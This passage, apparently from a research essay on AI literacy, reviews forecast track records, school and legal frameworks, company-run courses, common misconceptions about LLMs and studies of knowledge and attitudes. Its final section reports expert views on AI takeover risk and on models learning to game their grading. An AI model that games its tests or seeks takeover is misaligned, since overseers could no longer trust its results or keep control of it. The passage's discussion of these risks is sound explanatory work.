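| Score on the FrontierMath mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
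| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the most famous kind | About 2054 (middle estimate of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most. On the programming test, Todd predicted that AI would score 23%, well above the average forecasts of the public, experts and superforecasters. But AI scored more than twice that a year before the forecast date.

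The December 2024 survey of AI researchers seems to have been wrong by about 28 years. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. These problems are a short list of the most important open questions in mathematics. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

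Todd gives two reasons for having been too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether this would last and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the early scores. When a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, but someone who expects it to gain two percentage points each time will predict only 12%.

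A pupil who had learned only that AI disappoints would have made the same kind of mistake, and probably a larger one. The old stories would have supported low forecasts for nearly everything in the table and given the pupil a sophisticated-sounding reason to ignore the test results as they came in.

One remedy is to keep adding newer forecasts to the record. If two of ten old forecasts came true and eight of ten recent ones did, then ten of the twenty were right, and a pupil would initially give the next forecast a 50% chance instead of 20%. The same evidence as before, ten times likelier if the forecast is right than if it is wrong, would then raise that chance to 91%.

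The recent results should not count as separate successes, though, because most came from one burst of progress in the same technology. If that progress had stalled, many would have failed together. The failures of the 1960s were also connected. Several early researchers thought mastering chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, and this wrong assumption encouraged many bad forecasts. Muehlhauser found a related problem in a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, about 70% of which came from only three groups of people.

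### Products and dates

People who distrust AI companies can accept all of Todd's figures and still argue that the companies oversell particular products and dates. Todd partly agrees, suggesting that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. A customer who bought a product for a feature promised for June could reasonably complain if it arrived the following summer.

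Even forecasts that turn out to be better than most can predict progress too early. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described unusually fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% after looking at more data in July. A development expected to take 12 months would take about 18 at 65% of the pace, or 16 at 75%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by then Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

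Products can also fail while the technology behind them improves. *Criticism of AI hypes*, a forum post, quotes the historian Thomas Haigh on voice assistants, which were supposed to transform people's lives. Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa devices. Haigh's other example, self-driving cars, is less convincing now. Elon Musk promised them years too early, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

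Large effects on the economy have come more slowly than high test scores. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Pupils therefore need more than one base rate. "AI will be able to diagnose this disease", "this company's program will do it by June" and "hospitals will need fewer doctors next year" are different kinds of prediction, with different track records. Someone who has seen AI beat forecasts on mathematics tests has good reason to take the first claim seriously, but much less reason to believe the other two.

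Pupils cannot use history to predict how the current boom will end. Senator describes three possibilities. Investors may become disillusioned, as they did with expert systems; expectations may settle slowly to a realistic level; or the technology may transform the world and justify the boom, as the internet did. The comparison with the 1980s is limited because expert systems could not learn and companies spent far less on them. Corporate investment in AI in 2024 was more than $252 billion, about 250 times the estimate for expert systems in 1985, before adjusting for inflation. A bigger boom can still end in disappointment, but the difference in scale makes the 1980s a weak guide on their own.

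### Do history lessons work?

Some courses already teach this material. Aalto University's *AI and Generative Models* first explains how early predictions failed and funding fell, then how machine learning, which began with work such as the perceptron, advanced. This order shows students that an idea that disappoints at first can succeed decades later.

Human-IST's *Hype Literacy Toolkit* (2026) is a free online course that teaches journalists, students and academics to recognise hype. It presents hype as a recurrent pattern in which technology companies overstate the benefits of their products and play down the harms. Students who learn to spot this pattern may see through more advertising, but they also need examples of bold claims that came true, or they may learn to call every impressive claim hype.

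Other scholars want students to learn a longer history. KU News' *Higher education needs 'AI literacy' when integrating such technology, article argues* reports on an article by Sean Kamperman and Harvey Graff, who think universities should teach about AI through the history of reading, writing and earlier writing technologies. They argue that this history exposes two myths in AI literacy programmes: that using AI well is a simple basic skill, and that learning it guarantees economic security. Learning this history would make students question promises about AI education as well as AI itself. Kamperman and Graff do not test this approach.

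No published experiment seems to have tested whether learning the history of AI makes people better at judging claims about it. EdSurge (2026) describes a teacher's lesson with a model of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, part of a project with 17 teachers of pupils in grades 3 to 12. An account of one lesson can show how pupils reacted to an old chatbot, but it can't show whether the lesson changed how they judge new claims.

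In Fan and colleagues' experiment on teaching how LLMs work, the control group watched a video about the history of AI while the others played the game about training an LLM. Everyone had a lesson of some kind, so the result does not show whether the video had any effect. The researchers measured compliance with a chatbot's requests rather than belief in forecasts.

A direct test would need at least three randomly assigned groups. One would study only failed forecasts, another would study failures and successes, and a third would spend the same time on something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the chances that a set of settled forecasts had come true, without knowing the outcomes. The set should include optimistic and dismissive forecasts from both the 1960s and the 2020s. If the group that studied only failures did well on the old forecasts and badly on the recent ones, they would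 have learned to distrust AI forecasts in general rather than how to judge them individually.

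## What AI courses teach, who provides them and how they age

Official plans for AI education concentrate on today's systems. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), an international framework for schools from the OECD and European Union, lists 19 competences, none of which is about the history of AI.

AI courses can teach people to use AI tools well, to understand how the tools work, and to judge claims about what AI can do. Someone can have one of these skills and lack another. An office worker, for example, may write excellent prompts without knowing what a token is. Most large programmes concentrate on the first two skills, and few if any test the third.

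### What schools teach and test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, released the framework with the European Commission in June 2026. CodeAI, an education organisation formerly called Code.org, supported the work. According to Rowe's (2026) launch post, also called *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. Schools can use the framework within existing subjects, without adding a new one.

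The framework has four parts. The first, "Engage with AI", has seven competences and covers recognising AI, describing how it works and checking its output. The other three have four competences each. "Create with AI" covers making things with AI, "Manage AI" covers deciding which work to give it, and "Shape AI" covers evaluating or improving AI systems. Every competence has basic, intermediate and advanced expectations, with a classroom activity for each. In one activity, pupils check an AI system's restaurant recommendations for their home town against other sources. In another, the teacher calls out everyday tasks, and for each one pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" and then defend their choice.

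Pupils learn to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. This is better than learning only to distrust it, because accepting a correct answer also counts as success.

The framework has much less on claims about AI. In the nearest activity, pupils pick a common myth and make a poster, video or podcast to correct it. The two suggested myths, "AI understands like humans" and "AI is always correct", both overstate AI. The framework gives no dismissive example, such as "AI is just autocomplete". If a teacher uses only these two myths, pupils may conclude that the less impressive description of AI is always the accurate one.

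The OECD will test some of these skills in PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will run the 2029 round in more than 90 countries and economies. That round will include a new test of media and AI literacy, in which students work in simulated online environments with social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*.

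*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the time on analysing and evaluating content and a quarter on creating it. The other half would go to finding information and using tools, working with others online, and acting responsibly.

A strong student on this test would trace an AI system's claims back to their original sources. This skill is useful, but it applies to claims made by AI rather than claims about AI. The test could also cover claims about AI, since a news story about an AI breakthrough is media content too. The draft suggests that science classes examine media coverage of AI breakthroughs and controversies, but its definition of analysing and evaluating does not require any test questions on such stories.

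The draft also recommends approaching digital content with "a healthy dose of skepticism". The test could reward discernment or mere suspicion, depending on how many reliable sources it includes and whether students lose marks for rejecting them.

### Laws and mass courses

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed an AI literacy duty on organisations that provide or use AI systems. Article 4 originally required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them.

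A weaker version of the AI Act's literacy requirement took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The new wording was a compromise between the Council of the EU, which wanted a voluntary rule, and the European Parliament, which wanted a stricter one. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason.

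An employer can therefore comply without finding out whether anyone learned anything. The duty also leaves out most of the public. A bank has to support the AI literacy of the staff who run its credit-scoring system, but not of the customers whose applications the system scores.

The United States has no equivalent duty for employers. A 2025 executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but participation is voluntary for employers, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank. States differ widely in the guidance they give schools, and 37 have official guidance, according to Gecker and Bynum's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), an Associated Press report. Utah requires school districts to have AI policies by July 2027, and over the past year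 its AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. South Carolina has no state guidance, so the Charleston County district, with 50,000 students, developed its own policy.

California's law on AI literacy in schools covers how developers build and train AI systems, how AI affects privacy and security, and social and ethical questions, according to GovTech's *Universities, Employers Increasingly Insist on AI Literacy*. These topics belong mostly to the second aim, understanding AI.

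Mass courses for adults are older than these laws. Finland's *Elements of AI*, a free online course on basic concepts, opened in 2018 and has had more than two million enrolments worldwide, though some of those who enrolled probably never finished. Its organisers hope to reach 1% of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. The British government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 in partnership with Google, Microsoft and IBM.

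| Programme | Main aims | What organisers test or record |
|---|---|---|
| OECD and EU school framework | Using and understanding AI | No test of its own, but it informs PISA 2029 |
| PISA 2029 | Judging and creating digital content | Performance on simulated tasks |
| EU AI Act | Informed use of AI at work | The employer's efforts, not what staff know |
| British courses for workers | Using AI at work | Completion, which earns a digital badge |

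Interface proposes that employers assess the competence of people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. For everyone else, it proposes relying mainly on training records. It also advises governments not to introduce certificates until researchers have developed sound tests for workers, because certificates could encourage box-ticking and untested courses. That seems right, since a certificate for attendance might make people more confident without making them better informed.

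### Companies as teachers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools training in how to use their AI tools. Nvidia has agreed to train 100,000 people in California, and Intel aims to train 30 million people by 2030. Maria De-Arteaga, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the magazine Fast Company that "Meta and Google would love to be teaching you their view of AI".

These companies earn money when people use AI, so they have an interest in what people learn about it. A company can benefit even from an accurate course if, for example, it teaches people to write prompts for the company's own chatbot but leaves out which tasks they should do without AI, or which ones a rival product does better. Interface finds that workplace training often puts productivity and tool use first. Such training serves the first aim and may do little for the other two. Companies might even lose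 sales by explaining AI well, if Tully and colleagues are right that AI becomes less appealing when it seems less magical.

The main argument for company-provided courses is that companies have money and expertise that schools lack. Gecker and Bynum report that thorough training is expensive and that children in poorer districts may miss out. Companies also know their own products best, including what changed in the latest version. A school that refuses their help may have no course, or one that describes systems from two years ago.

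However, a school can accept a company's money or knowledge without letting it decide what to teach. Google gave $1 million to a project at the City University of New York, in which 75 professors will spend three years developing ways to teach AI literacy in their own subjects. Even so, Luke Waltzer, who leads the project, says that there is "definitely a lot of hype" about generative AI and that nothing about its adoption is inevitable. Google may still have some influence, since it chose which project to support and the university may want another grant.

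Schools can also find money elsewhere. In Utah, a local healthcare provider gave a $500,000 grant for a team that travelled the state and held over 150 training sessions, or about $3,300 a session.

Nobody seems to have compared what people learn from company courses with what they learn from independent ones. Until someone does, the safest arrangement is probably for companies to supply money and technical facts while an independent body decides what a course must cover and writes the test. Britain has done part of this. Companies develop the courses, and a public body, Skills England, sets the benchmark they have to meet.

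Companies also influence people outside the classroom. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,029 American parents and 1,019 educators. IBM, which sells AI and offers courses on it, commissioned the survey. Technology companies were a source of information about AI in education for 21% of the parents and 15% of the educators, and social media for 52% and 39%. Of the educators, 83% were confident they were prepared to teach AI literacy. This was a self-rating, and Gecker and Bynum report that very few teachers say they have had formal training in how AI works.

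Independent teachers can have biases too. Steinbrueck, who gives public workshops on AI, argues in a 2026 essay that many courses repeat the industry's hype and that skills such as prompt writing "age like milk". Steinbrueck also objects when courses warn about AI's mistakes and then add that AI keeps getting better. That remark is true, although teachers can use it to excuse mistakes, and pupils who never hear it may assume that today's limits are permanent. The essay describes generative AI as "error-prone" and lacking common sense, as if these were fixed properties. Lessons based on such descriptions could go out of date as fast as tips on prompts.

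### The garbled map

Gecker and Bynum describe a training session for teachers in Charleston before the 2026 school year. Amanda Bickerstaff is the founder of AI for Education, which trains teachers and helps schools write AI policies. At the session, she told an AI tool to "create a map of the world". The teachers gasped and laughed. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and dozens of other names were misspelled or meaningless. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wanted to stop children trusting AI too much.

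The map is a clear example of an AI mistake, which is enough to disprove the myth that AI is always correct. But it came from a single request to a single tool, so it does not show how often AI gets maps wrong. It is also little evidence of what a chatbot knows, because a system that fails to draw legible labels in a picture may still do well at answering a question about Africa in words.

Suppose a pupil who has seen the demonstration tries it at home a year later, and a newer model draws the map perfectly. The pupil could reasonably conclude that this problem has gone and that others may remain. But the pupil might instead decide that AI no longer makes mistakes, since the only evidence of them has disappeared. Or the pupil might decide the teacher was wrong about AI and stop listening to warnings that are still true, such as the one about invented sources. Either of these last two conclusions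 could lead the pupil to rely on AI too much, which the lesson was meant to prevent.

Pupils who never repeat the test may still believe as adults that AI cannot label a map, and so refuse to use a system that can.

Spotting silly mistakes is also poor practice for spotting serious ones. Anyone can see that "Sopth" is not a country, but an invented study with a plausible title and real-sounding authors looks like a real one. Charleston's course for students does warn that a chatbot may make up studies, and tells students to "always verify any factual information" they get from it. That advice will remain useful after the map demonstration stops working.

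A list of AI's limits goes out of date faster when the technology improves faster. Suppose a class learns ten things AI cannot do, and developers overcome the same share of the remaining limits every year. The table shows how many of the ten limits would remain.

| Share of remaining limits overcome each year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.3 |

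The percentages are invented, but the time periods are realistic. PISA's test will take place three years after the first draft of its framework, and a 13-year-old typically has about five years of school left. At 30% a year, a pupil who still remembered the whole list when they left school would be wrong about roughly eight of the ten items.

Teachers can make the map demonstration last longer by repeating it each year. Pupils can write down their predictions, give the same request to several tools, and keep the results for the next year's class. A correct map then becomes part of the lesson instead of spoiling it.

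### From a true statement to a false one

Facts about how developers train AI change more slowly than facts about what AI cannot do, but pupils can draw false conclusions from facts about training. Two of the six misconceptions that Lin analyses begin this way. For each one, Lin identifies what is true in it, which distinction it misses and what mistake follows.

The first is "just autocomplete". Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

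1. Developers train an LLM to predict the next token.
2. Everything the model writes is therefore a series of predictions.
3. To predict text, a model only needs to know which words tend to appear together.
4. The model therefore cannot do anything that requires more than this.

The first two steps are true, though the first leaves out the later training with human preferences and other rewards. The argument fails at the third step, because the training goal does not determine what a model has to learn to reach it. For example, a model given "17 × 24 =" predicts well only if it assigns a high probability to 408. No collection of text contains every possible multiplication, so a model that predicts the answers reliably must have learned more than which numbers often appear together.

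The first step is equally true of all LLMs, so it also cannot explain why some can do things that others cannot, or why AI's best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in 2026.

Lin argues that people who say "just autocomplete" confuse a model's training goal with the finished product, and so overlook what the product can do with tools and repeated attempts. AlphaEvolve, for example, combines an LLM that proposes solutions with a program that scores them, and uses the best ones to produce new proposals. On 67 mathematical problems, it found the best-known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, while the LLM was still predicting tokens. Lin adds that this method works best when a program can check the answers, so success in mathematics does not guarantee success at tasks such as writing a fair school policy.

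The second misconception is that LLMs have "no understanding at all". Lin discusses it together with the opposite misconception, that they think like humans. It is partly true, because LLMs can do many tasks without a human-like mind or a body, but it leaves out the distinction between competence (doing a task well) and agency (having beliefs and goals of one's own). Lin also separates functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately in different tasks, from the understanding that comes with human experience.

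People who lose track of these distinctions may hear that an LLM understands nothing and conclude that it cannot explain a clause in a contract, or see it explain the clause well and conclude that it has beliefs and feelings. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably, and treating what kind of mind it has as a separate question.

Official teaching materials do not always distinguish claims about human experience from claims about what AI can do. One of the school framework's basic expectations is that pupils know AI "lacks authentic context or understanding". Vargas-Madriz and colleagues write that LLMs do not "understand" the information they process. Both statements are defensible if they refer to human experience, but a 12-year-old could easily take them to mean that AI cannot do anything that normally requires understanding.

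The framework also encourages advanced pupils to explain AI tools in terms of "programmed processes" rather than human qualities. For LLMs, this replaces one misleading description with another, because nobody programmed the patterns that a model learns from its data. Elsewhere, the framework includes a lesson that correctly distinguishes systems that follow rules from systems that learn from examples.

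Lin's own account also has weaknesses. Lin treats it as settled that LLMs are not conscious, but philosophers disagree about this. Lin also includes the fact that a model does not keep learning while people use it, which developers may change. Lin does not test whether people who learn these distinctions judge AI any better.

People can draw exaggerated or dismissive conclusions about AI from true statements about training. The table gives examples of both, with a way to check each conclusion.

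| True statement | False conclusion | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train LLMs to predict text | An LLM cannot solve a new problem | Make up a problem and work out the answer first |
| An LLM does not experience the world as a person does | An LLM cannot explain a joke | Ask it to explain several jokes, including an original one |
| LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text | An LLM can answer any factual question correctly | Ask about a subject you know well |

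### Teaching people to check

The checks in the table are methods, which tend to stay useful for longer than facts. A pupil who has learned that AI cannot draw maps will need a new lesson when that changes, unless they have also learned to try the current model themselves.

But trying a model a few times does not show how reliable it is, even though one success disproves the claim that AI cannot do something and one failure disproves the claim that it is always right. If a chatbot gives five right answers out of five, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 right answers out of 20, it could still be as high as 14%. These figures assume that the questions were a fair sample of what the person will ask later.

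People can check answers this way only if they know enough to recognise a wrong one. The Fast Company article advises beginners to start with subjects they know well. This helps them learn what a chatbot's mistakes look like, although the chatbot may be more or less accurate in unfamiliar subjects. Results from one product also may not apply to another, since models differ in how often they guess when they lack the information to answer.

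Looking up a recent test solves some of these problems, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions to which they already know the answers. Pupils still need to find out who ran the test, when, and on which version of the model, and whether the questions resemble their own task. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model gives good medical advice. The free version of a chatbot may also be weaker than the model that was tested.

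Some methods go out of date as well. Counting fingers was once a good way to spot AI-made images. One activity in the school framework is already ageing. It asks pupils to match tools to tasks, with "AI for summarising, search engines for research", but many chatbots now search the web and search engines write summaries with AI. Checking an important claim against an independent source should stay useful for much longer, because it does not depend on how any particular system works.

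Fixed facts are still worth teaching, because pupils cannot test everything themselves and some facts help them decide what to test. If they know that a chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong, they have a reason to check its answers. Trials have not yet shown which kind of teaching works better, since the French workshop, where pupils tried out prompts, differed from the Estonian text in too many other ways.

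The school framework includes both kinds, but at different stages. The statement that AI lacks understanding is a basic expectation in the first part. Judging a system with test cases and benchmarks comes in the fourth part, which the OECD and European Union consider feasible only for pupils who have the competences in the other three. A school that runs out of time before the fourth part will have taught that statement but not how to find out what a system can do.

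## Why correct knowledge may not settle what people believe

Two people can learn the same accurate facts about AI and still disagree about whether to trust it. Researchers who study public attitudes to science have argued about this since the 1980s. Much of the argument concerns the deficit model, the idea that people hold mistaken or hostile views because they lack knowledge, and that teaching will correct those views.

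### The deficit model and its critics

Critics often trace the model to the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), known as the Bodmer report after Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. The group wanted every pupil to study science until 16, newspapers to carry more of it, and scientists to treat explaining their work as a duty. Its members thought that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry, and warned that an uninformed public was "very vulnerable to misleading ideas" about subjects such as diet. Supporters of AI literacy say something similar about AI.

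Bodmer's group took a more careful view than the model that critics describe. The group defined understanding to include the methods and limits of science as well as the facts. It expected wider understanding to produce better-informed decisions, but wrote that people would not automatically agree as a result. It also had little evidence about what the public knew, because nearly all published surveys of adults had measured attitudes.

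Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, described a case in which the experts' knowledge was wrong. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects as negligible. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but it became indefinite, and 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote. The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which hold caesium. The hills had acid peat, and caesium passed from it back into the plants that the sheep ate.

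The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not. When the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a treatment for contaminated land, farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Wynne interviewed the farmers and concluded that their distrust came from their experience of the experts, not from ignorance of science. They remembered, for example, the secrecy after a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site. A lesson based on the scientists' model would only have made the farmers more confident in a wrong prediction. But Wynne chose a case in which experts made a serious mistake, so it cannot show how often distrust leads people to the right answer. Even the farmers who disbelieved the three-week forecast had no way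 of knowing how long the caesium would last.

British institutions later moved away from the deficit model. In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised it for treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge, and called for more dialogue. The Royal Society's 2026 follow-up to the Bodmer report describes this change and cites a survey in which 87% of people in the UK trusted scientists who work for universities. A smaller share trusted scientists who work in industry. This is a problem for AI education because companies build most of the leading AI systems and know the most about them.

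### How closely knowledge and attitudes are linked

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, combined 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents answered quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their opinions of science or of particular technologies. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and education.

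Overall, people whose knowledge scores were one standard deviation higher had attitudes 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. In a group of 100 people ranked by attitude, that would move someone from the middle up about three places. The link depended on the subject, as the table shows. The figures are sums of the coefficients that Allum and colleagues published.

| Attitude towards | Link with general science knowledge | Link with knowledge of biology and genetics |
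|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for genetic medicine are imprecise, and the 0.22 is not clearly different from the 0.14 for general science knowledge. For genetically modified food, general science knowledge had almost no link to people's opinions, while knowledge of biology and genetics had a somewhat stronger one. Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge close to the subject matters most. If that is also true of AI, lessons about AI should be more strongly linked to people's opinions of it than general science education is, though the effect could still be small.

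*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey and found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries. The correlation held both for tested knowledge and for people's ratings of their own knowledge.

These correlations don't show that teaching people science makes them like it, since people who already like science may learn more of it. Allum and colleagues avoided claiming a cause. A favourable attitude also doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs.

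### When people who know more disagree more

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested the deficit model on a subject that already divided Americans. A representative sample of 1,540 adults rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also took a science quiz and a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

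People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were very slightly less worried, with correlations with concern of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. If ignorance explained low concern, they should have been more worried.

People's values mattered far more. On average, "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, rated the risk at 7.4, while "hierarchical individualists", who favour established authority and dislike interference with individuals and business, rated it at 3.15. Higher scores on the combined test of science and numeracy went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the highest scorers, and the same was true of nuclear power.

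Most of the gap was there regardless of test scores. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 3 points (the whole sample's was 3.4), the correlations would imply a gap of about 3.7 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average on the test and 4.9 points among those who scored one above.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have good personal reasons to share their group's view. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but they can lose friends over it. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may find that his coworkers avoid him. People who are better at science and mathematics may also be better at finding arguments for their own side. The survey did not test this explanation, and the researchers said that doing so would require experiments. Because the survey measured correlations at one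 point in time, it could not show the "polarizing impact" in the paper's title. The science quiz asked questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and did not test what people knew about the climate.

People who know more can disagree more and still be more accurate on average. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (2022) cites research in which highly educated people were less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, although political ideology made the most difference among them. Suppose education raises acceptance of a true claim from 90% to 98% in one party and from 50% to 54% in another of the same size. The gap between the parties grows from 40 to 44 percentage points, but average acceptance rises from 70% to 76%.

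Other researchers have had trouble confirming the idea that good reasoners use their skill to defend their side. The best-known evidence for it is a later experiment by Kahan and others, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, in which participants interpreted a table of results that was easy to misread. Numerate people did much better than others when the table was about a skin treatment. When the same numbers were about gun control, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate.

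In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political subjects, including gun control and immigration. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, so group loyalty mattered. But numeracy helped just as much when the right answer went against their politics. The sample was large and representative, so this result can't be blamed on unrepresentative sampling, as defenders of the original result had done with earlier failures to repeat it.

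This is strong evidence against one explanation for the 2012 survey, but it does not overturn the survey's results. People who know more science may pay more attention to what their side says about the climate. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) studied a wider range of controversial subjects and found that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs about science, and they recommend teaching more of it. Evidence does not usually make people's existing views more extreme. In *Contested science* (2021), about 12% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of climate change after seeing evidence about it. For nanotechnology, which divides people less, about 9% did.

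### The parties change places on AI

Americans' confidence in AI has recently differed by party, and the gap has reversed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Confidence among all adults barely changed and stood at 46%, so the national figure did not show the opposite shifts within the two parties.

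In a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. A change in what people know about AI is unlikely to explain this difference. Supporters of both parties saw the same systems improve over the same period, which should have moved them in the same direction unless they heard very different things about it. The government, however, did change. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced AI, which Axios suggests may have reassured some Republicans.

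This could be reasonable, even though it looks like party loyalty. Whether AI serves the public interest depends partly on who controls and regulates it. A Democrat who trusted the previous government to regulate AI but does not trust this one has a reason to lose confidence, even if their beliefs about the technology have not changed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, which fits this explanation. Wynne's farmers similarly judged scientific advice by the record of the people who gave it.

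The Rutgers surveys cannot distinguish loyalty from a judgement of this kind, because they did not follow the same people over time or establish why answers differed. Some people may also have changed party. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the other polls make it less likely that the reversal is due only to who took part.

The reversal also doesn't show that knowledge makes no difference. To find out, researchers would have to test people's knowledge of AI and track the same people's opinions through a change of government. If high scorers stayed equally confident while low scorers moved with their party, knowledge would seem to offer protection. If high scorers moved most, AI would resemble climate change in Kahan and colleagues' survey. The researchers would also have to ask separately about confidence that AI will serve the public and belief in its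 abilities.

AI is also less divisive between the parties than climate change in other ways. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports no party difference in general concern. In an NBC News poll described by The Washington Times (2026), voters trusted neither party to handle AI well.

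Teachers may therefore still be able to discuss AI without pupils treating each fact as a point for one side. Kahan and colleagues recommend that people from different communities explain the science, so that accepting it does not seem to threaten anyone's values. Keeping questions of fact apart from questions of trust would also help. Supporters of both parties can check whether a model can read an X-ray as accurately as a doctor. But two pupils who understand the model equally well can reasonably disagree about whether a hospital or government will use it well, because that is a judgement about people.

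### When the experts disagree

Even leading experts disagree on some questions about AI. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

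The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower change. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), from the same month, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. His middle estimate for when work would be fully automated was 2040.

A basic course cannot settle how likely an AI takeover is. Pupils can learn in an afternoon how developers use human feedback, but one of the people who developed the method is among the most worried about a takeover, while other specialists who understand it equally well are less worried. The likelihood depends partly on how far AI can speed up its own development and whether developers can detect a model that games its tests. Nobody knows enough for a teacher to present either view as correct. The track record of past forecasts gives pupils a starting estimate, but few of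 those forecasts concerned anything like an AI takeover.

A course can still teach people to reject bad arguments on both sides. "AI only predicts text, so it could never be dangerous" fails whether or not Christiano is right, because a product can turn predicted text into commands that other software carries out. "A chatbot told me that it wants to be free, so a takeover is coming" also fails, because a model can write that it wants to be free without wanting to be.

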